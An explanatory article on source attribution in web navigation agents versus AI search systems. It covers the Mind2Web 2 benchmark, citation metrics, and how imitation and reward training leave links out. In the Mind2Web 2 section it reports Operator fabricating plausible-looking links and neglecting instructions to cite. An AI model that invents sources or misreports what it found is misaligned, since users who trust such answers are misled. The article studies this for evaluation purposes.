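# Source attribution in web agents trained for navigation

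## Web agents, AI search systems and source attribution

Source attribution means linking each claim in an answer to a page that supports it. AI search products, which query a search engine and write up the results, usually put links beside their statements. Web agents, which operate a browser by clicking and typing as a person would, tend to return only the answer, sometimes even when told to include links. Both run on large language models (programs that generate text or commands one small piece at a time), and the same company often sells both. Researchers have explained the difference by how developers train the agents, which tools the agents use, and how the model writes its final answer, though some of this explanation is inferred rather than measured.

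### One request, three kinds of system

Suppose a user types "find three white desks under $200 and give their prices".

A navigation agent is a model trained to carry out tasks in a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. An early one was Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes its loop, in which the model receives a screenshot, reasons in words about the next step, and outputs an action such as a click. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the version for developers, in which the surrounding software performs the action, captures the updated screen and sends it back, until the model stops requesting actions. Other companies' versions work in much the same way. The model in Google's *Computer Use* takes the request and a screenshot and returns an action such as clicking or typing, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives its model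 17 tools, including one for zooming in.

For the desks, such an agent might open a furniture shop's website, search for "white desk", set a price filter to $200, scroll through the results and open three product pages. It then writes a short message with three names and three prices. None of these steps produces a link, so the user gets one only if the model copies out the page's address. That address may have appeared in a bar at the top of the screenshots, but it would be missing if the software captured only the page itself. OpenAI's current guide also describes browser tools that can give the model the page's text and the address of each open tab, which makes the copying easier.

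An AI search system is a product that queries a search engine, reads the results and writes an answer, usually with links. It works mostly from text. With OpenAI's web search tool, as of November 2026, a model can run a search, open a page or look for a passage in one. In Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model receives each result with the title and web address of its page. For the desks, the system would run a query or two, read what shops have published, and write three lines with a link after each. The prices may be out of date. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, systems without live browsing often gave outdated or invented details.

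AI search tools build source links into their output format. OpenAI's tool adds inline citations by default and records the address, title and position of each one. Developers who display the results must make the citations prominent and clickable. Anthropic's web search always includes citations and attaches up to 150 characters of the cited text to each. OpenAI's tool can also list every address the model consulted, which is often more than the answer cites.

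A deep research agent searches and reads for minutes or longer, then returns a cited answer or report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces this process to three actions: search, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets. A fetch returns the raw content of one page, which is added to an evidence pool. The model then writes its report from the question and the pool. When OpenAI launched its deep research product, The Decoder reported that it takes between 5 and 30 minutes per request. Given the desk request, a deep research agent might compare a dozen shops and return a table with delivery costs and a link in every row.

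Web agents and AI search systems overlap. OpenAI's deep research model also clicks and scrolls, and *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agents, lists several research systems that combine a search interface with browser control. In *HYWE*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a single model that switches between searching and controlling a browser, because each method fails at some tasks that the other can do. One of their tasks was to find a Bible verse and play its American Sign Language video on a particular site. A search agent found the verse but could not play the video. A browser agent got lost and reached its limit of 100 steps, while the combined model completed the task in nine.

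Cai and colleagues also measured how much information search cannot reach. They had a browser agent collect facts from live websites, such as prices and the number of items left after filtering, and then gave a search agent a limited budget to recover them. The search agent recovered about 40%, and another 18% depended on interaction with the page. A navigation agent is therefore sometimes the only one of these systems that can get the desk's price, and when it gives no link, the user cannot easily find that price by searching.

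### Changing something and reporting something

Much of what navigation agents do is carry out actions, which need no source in the usual sense. If an agent is asked to book a restaurant, the user can look at the confirmation to see whether the booking exists. A source is needed when the agent returns a claim, such as the price of a desk. The claim may be false, and the natural way to check it is to look at a page that shows the price.

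OpenAI's current guide to computer use contains two small examples. In one, the model types the name Mira into a visitor-badge form and clicks a button, and the script checks that the page now reads "Badge ready: Mira". In the other, the model clicks to reveal the details of a parcel and reports a locker number and a pickup code. That script prints the page's text next to the model's answer so the developer can compare them, which a user who receives only the answer cannot do.

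Many requests combine changing something on a site with finding information. Among the prompts OpenAI used to demonstrate Operator's model, creating a shopping list in a to-do app (10 successes in 10 attempts) is purely a change of state, and looking for a townhouse in Seattle within a budget (3 in 10) is a search for information. A third prompt asks for an overview of the differences between bear species and also asks the agent to save the links, so the user thought of the sources without prompting from the product. Another asks the agent to take a grammar quiz on the Cambridge Dictionary site and report its score. A link can't support that claim, because the score exists only in that browser session and anyone who follows the link will find a fresh quiz. A screenshot would be the closest thing to a source.

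OpenAI advises developers to use web search for public information that needs no interaction, and computer use for forms and tasks inside applications. Navigation agents would rarely have claims to attribute if everyone followed this advice, but people also use them to find information, and researchers have good reason to do so. *WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has 680 questions whose answers lie several clicks deep in the websites of conferences, universities and other organisations, and it restricts the agent's actions to clicking. Every task ends in a claim, but the grading only compares the agent's answer with a reference answer and doesn't check where the agent found it.

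### Missing, invalid and unsupported

*Mind2Web 2* separates three ways in which attribution can fail, and the desks show how they differ.

- **Missing attribution** is a claim with no source. The answer gives $179 for the first desk and stops there.
- **Invalid attribution** is a link that is dead, malformed or invented. The user clicks and gets an error page.
- An **unsupported claim** has a link that works, but the page does not back the claim. Either the model found the right page and misreported it (the page shows $219), or it linked an irrelevant page, perhaps one about white chairs.

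Source attribution is separate from correctness. An answer that the desk costs $179 may be correct even without a link. Whether a cited page supports an answer can also change over time, since shops change their prices. *Mind2Web 2* therefore saved copies of the cited pages before grading.

The three failures leave the user with different amounts of work. A missing source is obvious at once, but the user has to start the search over. The user can detect an invented link by clicking it. An unsupported claim is the hardest to notice, because the user has to open the cited page and read it. Such claims are also common. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared citations in answers from ten search-connected models with the text of the cited pages, wherever they could retrieve it, and found that the answer distorted its source in 30.6% of cases. A system that always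 gives links therefore solves only the problem of missing sources, and we can learn little about the other two problems from a study of missing links.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced two measures that recur in research on citations. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

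Take an answer with ten claims and six citations, each citation attached to a different claim, and let five of the six support their claims. Recall is 5/10, or 50%. Precision is 5/6, or about 83%. Of the five claims that fail, four have no citation and one has a bad one. Now remove citations step by step and leave the ten claims as they are:

| Citations left in the answer | Supporting | Recall | Precision |
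| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 5 (the bad one removed) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0/0, undefined |

Citation precision rises to 100% and stays there while the user loses nearly all the sources. Once no citations remain, precision is undefined. Measuring precision alone therefore does not reveal missing attribution, and it even gives a better score to a system that cites only in easy cases.

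*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) averages precision over all citations in the dataset. An answer without citations does not affect that average, so a system that cited perfectly in half its answers and gave no sources in the other half would score 100%. Of the 112,000 answers in Seo and colleagues' data, 8,069 had no citations. The figure of 30.6% is based on citations, so it also leaves those answers out.

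Citation recall penalizes uncited statements but does not distinguish them from other failures. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, a statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited text supports it, and 0 otherwise. A claim with no link therefore gets the same score as one with a dead or irrelevant link, so measuring how often sources are missing requires counting the uncited claims directly.

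Liu and colleagues combined citation recall and precision into a citation F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For the six-citation answer, it is about 0.63. Their human annotators found an average recall of 51.5% and an average precision of 74.5% across four AI search products in early 2023. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave inline citations at the time, so their low scores would have been trivial. This was reasonable, but it means the averages describe only products that already cited sources.

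Citation scores depend partly on how the definitions treat a citation that supports only part of a claim. If a sentence credits cycling with better heart health and lower cholesterol, and one page covers the heart and another the cholesterol, Liu and colleagues count both citations as good, because the two support the whole sentence together but not separately. *Wyvern* (2026) gets a similar result automatically by using a language model to judge whether the cited texts together support the claim. A citation counts if it supports the claim by itself or if the other citations fail to support the claim without it.

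Recall also depends on which statements are thought to need a source. Liu and colleagues required one for every statement about the outside world, even "the Pope is Catholic", reasoning that what is obvious to one reader is not obvious to another. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* holds that some statements need none. If two of the four uncited claims in the example needed no source, recall would rise from 50% to 5/8, or 62.5%, with no change to the answer.

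### Imitation and reward

Developers make agents by training a general language model further, and two methods matter here.

In imitation learning, a model learns from recorded demonstrations to predict what the demonstrator did next. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the reasoning, actions and observations. The demonstrators may be people or other AI systems. Cai and colleagues used AI agents, which attempted 25,662 tasks, and kept 3,735 trajectories after review. Training on these and 7,000 public search trajectories raised their model's success on 100 mixed tasks from 28% to 47%. The model learns from the demonstrator's final message as well as the clicks, so if demonstrations end in answers without sources, it learns to leave sources out. WebGPT, a research model that OpenAI published in 2021, learned to collect quotations from people who saved them as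 they browsed.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts a task, usually many times, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a numerical reward. Training then makes the choices in high-reward attempts more probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the agent completed the task or got the final answer right. In the desk example, it might be 1 if all three desks are white, cost under $200 and have the right prices, and 0 otherwise. A citation reward depends on whether the cited pages support the answer.

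If two attempts name the same three desks correctly but only one includes links, the outcome reward gives both a score of 1, so training does not favour the links. Adding a citation reward of 0.5 raises the linked attempt's score to 1.5, so links become more common. The outcome reward does not penalise links either, so a model that already cited sources could keep the habit, or lose it by accident as training changes other things. One member of OpenAI's deep research team stated the general lesson, "you get what you optimize for", in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*.

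Reinforcement learning does not by itself make agents omit their sources. OpenAI used it to train both Operator's model and deep research, which returns cited reports. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* describes training on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python. OpenAI's safety report on the same system, *Deep research*, adds that some tasks had known answers that a program could grade, and that the model learned to write comprehensive reports as well as find specific facts.

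## What a browser agent did when asked to cite its sources

*Mind2Web 2* provides the most direct evidence that a browser agent leaves out sources. The researchers told ten AI systems, including OpenAI's browser agent Operator, to link every claim to a source, and then checked the links. Operator struggled to follow the instruction, and some of the links it did give were wrong. The researchers attributed the missing sources to how developers design and train web agents, but they did not test this explanation.

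### Choosing tasks that a link can support

The researchers wanted tasks that people actually have and find tedious. In one of the 130, the user wants a white bed frame, desk, chair, floor lamp and two-door wardrobe from IKEA for $200 to $600 in total. In another, the user wants to find the first change that added a model called LLaVA to a well-known software library, with the date and its contributors' names. Annotators proposed tasks from their own needs, experts revised them, and at least two more people completed each task before it entered the benchmark. Every task had to take a person at least five minutes. Writing the tasks and the programs that grade them took over 1,000 hours.

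The people who validated the tasks also tried to remove those whose evidence couldn't be reached through a link. Their instructions ruled out tasks that need a login, facts that appear only after the user clicks a button or searches within a site, and pages with unstable addresses, such as lists of search results. Missing links are therefore harder to excuse, because nearly everything in these tasks had a suitable page to cite.

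The researchers collected answers between April and June 2025 and ran every task three times on each system. For all but one system they used the product's public website and copied the answers by hand. They published 10 tasks for developers to practise on, and the main scores come from the other 120.

### How a missing link costs points

Each task has its own judge script, which breaks the task into small checks. The average script has 34 checks and the largest has 357. A language model from Anthropic drafted the scripts, and people corrected them in two rounds.

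The judge program uses another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, as both an extractor and a verifier. The extractor pulls names, prices and links out of the answer and is instructed not to add a link that the answer lacks. The verifier checks whether a claim holds, either by simple logic or by reading the saved text and a screenshot of the cited page. It must treat the claim as unsupported if the page is irrelevant or does not load. One good source per claim is enough even if the answer also cites a bad one, so the scoring is closer to citation recall than to citation precision.

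The checks form a tree. Each leaf is a single check that scores 0 or 1, and each node above the leaves gets a score from its children. Some children are critical, which means that the parent fails if they fail. Write s(v) for the score of a node v, K(v) for its critical children and N(v) for its other children. Then:

- s(v) = 0 if any child in K(v) scores below 1.
- s(v) = the average score of the children in N(v), if every child in K(v) scores 1 and N(v) is not empty.
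- s(v) = 1 if every child in K(v) scores 1 and N(v) is empty.

Critical children therefore act as a gate and add nothing to the average. The score at the top of the tree is the task's score. *Partial completion* is the average of these scores over all tasks, and the *success rate* is the share of tasks that score exactly 1.

The researchers made a source check critical wherever it was reasonable to expect a link. In the IKEA task, the top node has one critical child, the check on the total budget, and five non-critical children, one for each piece of furniture. The wardrobe in turn has four critical children: it must come from IKEA, be white, have two doors and have the price that the answer gives. The price check needs a page to compare with. Suppose an agent finds five suitable items and reports every price correctly, and consider what happens as links disappear:

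| Answer | Budget check | Items that pass | Task score | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five correct items, five links | passes | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | yes |
| Same items, no link for the chair | passes | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | no |
| Same items, no links at all | passes | 0 of 5 | 0 | no |
| Five linked items costing $640 in total | fails | 5 of 5 | 0 | no |

The chair without a link scores the same as a black chair or a chair with a dead link, so an answer can score 0 even if every detail is correct.

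The penalty can be larger when one part of a task depends on another. In the script for the LLaVA task, the first check passes only if the answer contains the identifier of the software change and at least one link for it. The script checks the parts in order and skips the rest if one fails. An agent that correctly named the change, its date and all its contributors, but linked no page about the change, would get no credit.

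To test whether the judge programs were reliable, the researchers had a person repeat 720 of the individual checks. The person and the programs disagreed on 35. A review found that the person was wrong in 27 of these and the programs in seven, which gives the programs an error rate of about 1%. The remaining disagreement came from two sources that gave different years. In four of the programs' seven errors, the evidence was in a collapsed section of the page that the saved copy did not show. A browser agent that opened such a section could cite the right page and still fail the check, but four cases in 720 can't explain much of Operator's result.

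### Operator's scores

The researchers tested two quick search products, seven deep research systems and Operator, the only one that worked mainly by controlling a browser. They also had seven people attempt a random subset of 30 tasks, with three people on each task.

| System | Partial completion | Success rate | Average time | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 6% | under 1 min | 314 words |
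| Perplexity Pro Search | 0.28 | 8% | under 1 min | 408 words |
| OpenAI Operator | 0.26 | 10% | 9.7 min | 160 words |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 0.26 | 11% | 13.7 min | 209 words |
| Claude Research | 0.32 | 10% | 7.4 min | 742 words |
| Grok DeepSearch | 0.40 | 18% | 2.6 min | 1,428 words |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.42 | 15% | 5.7 min | 585 words |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 18% | 7.4 min | 3,357 words |
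| Grok DeeperSearch | 0.52 | 27% | 5.7 min | 1,362 words |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 28% | 8.4 min | 559 words |
| People (30 tasks) | 0.79 | 54% | 18.4 min | 186 words |

Operator tied with ChatGPT Search on partial completion and fully completed about five more of the 120 tasks. OpenAI's deep research system scored about twice as high as either. The researchers attribute Operator's weakness mainly to working in a browser, where pages are cluttered, there are many possible actions, and the record of earlier steps grows long. Some search-based systems can also look up several things in parallel, while Operator visited pages one at a time.

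Wrong answers, incomplete answers and missing sources all lower these scores, so we can't tell how many points Operator lost for leaving out links, or how it would have ranked on correctness alone. But Operator was able to cite its sources. A task counts as a success only if every critical check passes, including the source checks, so Operator must have supplied nearly all the required links in about a dozen tasks per run.

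Operator's answers were the shortest, at 160 words on average, but they still had room for the links it left out. The people's answers averaged only 186 words, and their instructions also required a link for every important piece of information.

Operator did relatively well on tasks where the information changes. The researchers identified 57 tasks that depend on the date or on facts such as current prices. Most systems did worse on these than on the other tasks, but Operator and the people, who could both look at the live page, did about as well or better. A link also makes it easier to recheck prices and availability, which a user may want to do before acting on them.

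Checking this kind of answer without links can take a long time. People who attempted the 30 tasks averaged 18 minutes and 110 pages across eight websites per task. The longest task took 44 minutes, and the most pages opened for one task was 375. These figures are probably too low, because people could stop after an hour, or after 30 minutes without a clear way forward. A reader given an unsourced answer might not have to repeat the whole search, since confirming a name is easier than finding it, but would still have to find the right pages.

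### The standard prompt and the stronger ones

Most systems received the same three instructions along with the task. The first was not to ask follow-up questions. The second was to search the web and not to provide critical information without searching. The third read in part, "Every claim and piece of information you provide must be supported by a source," and also required relevant links for each claim.

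*Mind2Web 2* reports that Operator and Gemini Deep Research, Google's system for writing research reports, occasionally neglected the instruction to cite sources, though it seems clear enough. The researchers kept the standard prompt for both systems and added one sentence for each.

The extra sentence for Operator required each item in a list of names, emails, products and the like to have "its own unique source URL that directly confirms the item". This suggests that Operator had been giving one link for a whole list, or links for only some of the items. Gemini's extra sentence required it to give sources for all other information even when the user had asked for particular links, such as a link to a product. Gemini had presumably been supplying only the requested links.

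The first version of *Mind2Web 2*, from June 2025, named OpenAI's deep research system instead of Gemini as the second system at fault, although it already included Gemini's modified prompt. The later version corrects the name.

The researchers did not publish a comparison of answers before and after the change, so the effect of the extra sentences is unknown. They found that Operator struggled to provide sources even with the stronger prompt. A user who asked for three white desks without mentioning links would probably have got fewer links.

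The paper calls these instructions system prompts, a term for text that a developer places before the user's conversation. But the researchers used Operator through its public website, where OpenAI's own instructions to the model presumably still applied. If those instructions required a short final message, for example, they could have conflicted with the request for links. Outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's instructions or several other parts of the product.

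### Missing sources, invented links and near misses

Human annotators checked the 30-task subset for errors in answers by Operator, ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro Search, and the deep research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face. They read one randomly chosen answer per task from each system, so Operator's errors come from 30 answers. They also labelled answers written by people. They looked for seven kinds of error, three in the answer's content and four in its sources, and a single answer could contain several.

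In the published example of missing attribution, Operator gave the birthplaces of Nobel Prize winners with no links to support them. It may have drawn them from parametric memory, the information a large language model retains from training, rather than from a page it failed to cite. *Mind2Web 2* notes that models sometimes answer from this memory without searching, which would leave an agent with no visited page to cite. In another example, OpenAI's deep research system made the same kind of error, with claims it had probably generated without looking anything up.

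Another of Operator's answers contained three links to pages that did not exist. The addresses followed the patterns that the Federal Reserve uses for speeches and Reuters uses for articles. The researchers judged the whole response to be a fabrication. A user who saw only the text of the links might well have trusted them.

The third example surprised the researchers most. In a task about finding fellowships, Operator navigated to the correct page but then reported an address that was wrong by a few words. The full records of its attempts showed that it often did this, possibly because it had to write the answer from a long record of earlier steps. Hugging Face's system, by contrast, invented an Amazon link without having visited Amazon.

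The paper shows the error rates only in a bar chart without printed values, so any figure for the share of Operator's answers that lacked sources would be a guess. According to the text, claims "often" lacked sources and Operator had a high percentage of invalid links, but it gives no numbers for either.

Even an exact figure would not give the share of claims without a source, because the annotators recorded only whether an answer contained the error at all. Their instructions include an example answer that lists two clothing shops, each with an address and a link to a product page. One shop's product page doesn't show the address, so the annotator should mark that address as missing attribution, although there is a link directly below it. An answer with one unsourced address would therefore count the same as one with no links.

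The researchers give one rate in the text, for answers that had either an invalid link or a claim that the cited page did not support. OpenAI's deep research system made at least one of these errors in 23% of tasks, or about seven of the 30. Every other system they examined, including Operator, did so in at least half. Both errors require a link, so at least 15 of Operator's 30 answers must have contained one. Operator did cite sources, but inconsistently, and its links were often invalid or did not support its claims.

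None of the human participants' answers contained invented web addresses, though they had other mistakes, such as listing the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution. The participants also worked in a browser, but they were instructed to paste each link into a document as they went, so they did not have to reconstruct the addresses later.

### The explanation from navigation training

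In *Mind2Web 2*, Operator struggled to give sources, but AI search systems did not. The paper's explanation is that developers usually design or train web agents to navigate, or to find information without citing it. This is plausible, since training that ignores sources does not reward a model for providing them.

OpenAI's disclosures about Operator fit this account. The *Operator System Card* (2025) says the model first learned to read screens and click accurately through supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. The training data included human trainers' demonstrations of how to solve tasks on a computer. The description does not mention citing sources. OpenAI also tested the model on 100 prompts resembling the uses it expected, such as purchases and email management, and found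 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The most serious included sending an email to the wrong recipient and ordering the wrong food item. OpenAI was mainly worried about actions going wrong, as one would expect for a product meant to act on a user's behalf.

This is still weak evidence. A summary of a few paragraphs can leave out a lot, and the researchers had no access to Operator's training data. They inferred a cause from the behaviour of one closed product, without comparing it with a similar agent that had learned to cite.

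Their phrase "designed or trained" also covers two different causes. ChatGPT Search and Operator differed in both training and tools. A search tool supplies addresses as text, while Operator had to copy them from screenshots. The same system card reports that Operator made mistakes when it copied random-looking strings from the screen, which could explain some wrong links even in a model well trained to cite. The researchers mention a third cause, that Operator lacked a good long-term memory for what it found and where it found it. All three causes were present together, and any of them could produce missing links.

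Gemini Deep Research also needed a stronger prompt, even though Google built it to write long reports with sources. Systems can evidently cite sources poorly without being trained for navigation. That training may still make the problem more common or more severe, but measuring the effect would take more than one browser agent.

The choice of systems makes the comparison harder to generalise. Before testing, the researchers excluded systems that could not reliably provide sources and some that were too weak to be informative, but they do not name them. If other browser agents were among those excluded, Operator was one of the better ones at citing, and the typical web agent of early 2025 was worse. If not, Operator may have been unusual. Either way, we can't infer from the study how often web agents in general omit sources.

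It is unclear which model the researchers tested. According to a notice from OpenAI (2025), the company switched Operator from a version of GPT-4o to a version of o3, which reasons at greater length, on 23 May 2025, while the researchers were collecting answers. *Mind2Web 2* does not report which model produced Operator's answers, or whether both did. The difference could matter for source attribution, since The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control* shows the newer model answering a request about restaurant bookings in more detail than the older one.

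A proper test would train two copies of the same model on the same browser tasks, with sources in the demonstrations or rewards for only one of them. The researcher would then give both the same tools and prompt, and count the claims each makes without a source. *Mind2Web 2* was an attempt to measure how well existing products search the web, and it makes the remark about training while describing errors. The remark is a reasonable hypothesis, and the study gives good evidence for the behaviour the hypothesis is meant to explain.

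### What became of Operator

OpenAI announced Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). On 17 July 2025, OpenAI updated the same page to say that it had integrated Operator into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent" and would close Operator's own website in the following weeks.

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, members of OpenAI's team explain that ChatGPT agent combined Operator with deep research. The model could read pages as text, control a visual browser and run commands on a virtual computer. The two OpenAI products that scored 10% and 28% were no longer sharply separate, so there was much less reason to expect ChatGPT agent to cite sources as Operator did.

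ChatGPT agent is no longer available either. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks and to a browser that runs in the cloud. *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) dates the product's announcement to 9 July 2026 and lists features including a full Chrome browser, internet access from code, and the ability to run several agents at once. OpenAI also closed Atlas, a separate web browser with agent features, in August 2026, ten months after its launch (TechRadar, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, 2026).

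The benchmark has also changed. According to the *Mind2Web 2* changelog, on 23 October 2025 the researchers rewrote several tasks so that their dates update over time, and released the grading scripts for all tasks, including those they had kept private. Developers can now train against those scripts, so later scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025. Nobody can test the spring 2025 version of Operator on the original questions, and its results describe an early product rather than the browser agents in use today.

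## How navigation training leaves sources out

Developers typically train a navigation agent first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In the best-known datasets and benchmarks for this work, an agent gets no credit for naming a source in its final message, and under the strictest answer checks it loses the point for doing so. Rewards like these give an agent no incentive to cite. It is harder to say how much this explains about commercial products, because their developers rarely publish what they reward.

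### Learning from recorded clicks

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of the benchmark on which Operator struggled to cite sources, is a well-documented example of imitation. It contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Paid workers proposed the tasks and then performed them in a browser that recorded every step. Each step consists of the element the worker chose, such as a button or a text box, and an operation (click, type or select an option). The average task took 7.3 steps.

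At each step in training, the model receives the task, the current page and the earlier actions, and predicts the next action. Since the pages have more than 1,000 elements on average, a small model first picks the 50 most promising, and a larger one chooses among them in groups of up to five. Training makes the model more likely to choose what the worker chose.

Deng and colleagues scored how often each model chose the right element, how closely its operation matched the worker's, and how often it got a whole step or a whole task right. On new tasks from websites seen in training, the model with the best step score got 52% of steps right but only 5.2% of whole tasks.

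None of these scores covers a final message, because the agent doesn't write one. A recording for "find a white desk under $200" would end with desks on the screen. The researchers also standardised where recordings stop. If the task was to find an item, they could end the recording at the list of search results. The agent then never opens the item's own page, which is the page a user would want as a source. They also removed superfluous steps from 187 tasks, so if a worker opened a second page only to confirm a price, they may have cut that step.

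This design was reasonable in 2023, when choosing the right button was already difficult. Later agents can also write to the user. *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* (2026) lists actions for clicking, scrolling, ending the task, and giving an "answer" as text. The text could contain a link, but the list has no action or field for a source.

### Rewards for reaching the right result

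Reinforcement learning needs a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a shop owner's control panel, and wrote 812 tasks for them. They call the checks that score these tasks reward functions, although they used them only to test agents. *WebNavigator* (2026), a system that gives agents a map of each website, defines the problem the same way, with each attempt ending in a reward of 0 or 1 depending on whether the agent completed the task correctly.

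WebArena checks written answers in three ways and the state of the website in a fourth. Suppose an agent completes each of these tasks correctly, with or without a link in its final message:

| Check | Example | Score without a link | Score with a link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is identical to the reference | Name the customer with the most cancellations | 1 | 0 |
| The answer contains the required text | Find a customer's name and email address | 1 | 1 |
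| A language model judges whether the answer means the same | Compare walking and driving times | 1 | 1, most likely |
| A program inspects the website | Post a question in the New York forum | 1 | 1 |

The first check accepts only "Samantha Jones", so adding a link to her order history would make a correct answer fail. For the forum task, a program finds the newest post and checks its text and forum, so the final message does not affect the result.

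Some of these programs do check the browser's final address. For example, when the task is to open the list of code changes awaiting the user's review, the program compares that address with the correct one. The agent gets no credit for telling the user which page it reached.

Links would have had little value in WebArena. Its websites are private copies, so their addresses work only where someone is running the test. Many of the questions also concern the user's own account, such as when they last bought shampoo.

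The baseline agents in WebArena were language models that received instructions and two worked examples but no further training. In one example, the user asks for the price of a fax machine. The input includes the page's text and address, but the model ends the task by answering only "$279.49". An agent that follows this example will give a price alone as a complete answer.

### Judging by screenshots

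Fixed reference answers are less suitable for live websites, where prices and pages change. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, wrote 643 tasks for 15 live sites and could give a stable reference answer for only 22.3% of them. They therefore used GPT-4V, a model that can read images, to judge whether the agent succeeded, based on the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots. It agreed with human graders 85.3% of the time.

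Under its instructions, the judge should trust a screenshot over an answer that contradicts it, but should "choose to believe the content" when the answer contains something that the screenshots don't show. A claim with no visible evidence can therefore pass, and citing a source for it would not improve the verdict.

The published examples of successful answers have no links. One gives the name of a salmon recipe, its rating and its preparation time. Another, for a task about air fares, contains no prices, only a statement that the agent has analysed the price graph and that the graph shows trends over two months.

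In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that this trust in the answer made the judge less reliable. They built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people grade six agents on it. WebVoyager's method matched the human grades on 73.9% or 78.7% of attempts, depending on the judge model. They identify invented content in the agents' answers as a primary cause of the mismatches.

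Their own judge, WebJudge, first lists the requirements of the task. It then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the highest-rated ones. Finally, it uses the task, the requirements, those screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge model, agreement rose to 85.7%.

WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues left it out because some agents don't return one and because the answers often contain invented details. Cai and colleagues, who later adapted WebJudge, describe the original as using the final answer too, but its published definition includes only the task, the actions and the screenshots.

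Leaving the answer out of the grading is a sensible way to measure whether an agent operated a website correctly. But Xue and colleagues also suggest that WebJudge could serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way could find the right price, report the wrong one and still receive the full reward. *Mind2Web 2* dealt with invented answers by grading the answer and requiring evidence for it.

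These graders do not need the agent to cite sources because they have its trajectory. The people who graded WebVoyager's agent received every screenshot and action, so they could see where a price came from. A user who gets only the final message cannot see this, so an answer that was easy to check during training may be hard for the user to check.

Other researchers have argued that success rates are too narrow a measure. In *Agent-E*, Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues (2024) also measured completion time, the number of calls to the language model, and whether the agent recognises its own failures. They call a failure "oblivious" when the agent gives a wrong answer or performs a wrong action without realising it. A source could help the user catch such an answer, but none of the added measures covers sources.

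OpenAI does not specify what earned a reward in its description of Operator's training, so we can't say whether giving a source could have changed the reward. Operator scored 87% on WebVoyager, and the human graders of Online-Mind2Web judged that it completed 61% of tasks. Neither score measures whether its answers had sources, so a developer who relied on such scores could easily have overlooked missing sources.

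### Why a reward for success does not favour links

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, shows how this works in detail. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt i receives the reward r(i), its advantage is:

A(i) = (r(i) − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

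Training makes the text and actions of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. Suppose an agent looks for the price of a desk four times and receives 1 for the right price and 0 for a wrong one:

| Attempt | Price | Link | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | yes | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | right | no | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | wrong | yes | 0 | −1 |
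| 4 | wrong | no | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Training reinforces the two successes equally, although only one has a link. Attempt 1 makes links more probable, and attempt 3 makes them less probable by a similar amount.

If a correct answer with a link earned an extra 0.5, the rewards would be 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be about +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. The successful attempt with a link would get more than twice as much reinforcement as the one without.

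If all four attempts succeed, every success-only reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 whether or not the answers contain links. An agent that has mastered a task therefore learns nothing more from it about how to present the answer.

The argument extends beyond groups of four. Treat the inclusion of a link as a single choice that the model makes with probability q. Let R(link) be the average reward of attempts with a link and R(bare) the average reward of attempts without one. The expected reward is then:

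q × R(link) + (1 − q) × R(bare)

Let θ be the model's tendency to include a link, expressed as log-odds, so that q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward changes with θ at the rate:

q(1 − q) × [R(link) − R(bare)]

Reinforcement learning pushes θ in whichever direction raises the reward. If links don't affect the reward, and attempts with links are otherwise as successful as those without, the difference in brackets is zero. On average, training then pushes the model neither towards links nor away from them. This is a simplification, because a real model makes thousands of connected choices, but it shows that links would become more common only if attempts with them received higher rewards.

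### How links can disappear anyway

If the demonstrations lack links, the agent starts leaving out sources in the imitation stage, and later rewarding it only for success does nothing to restore them.

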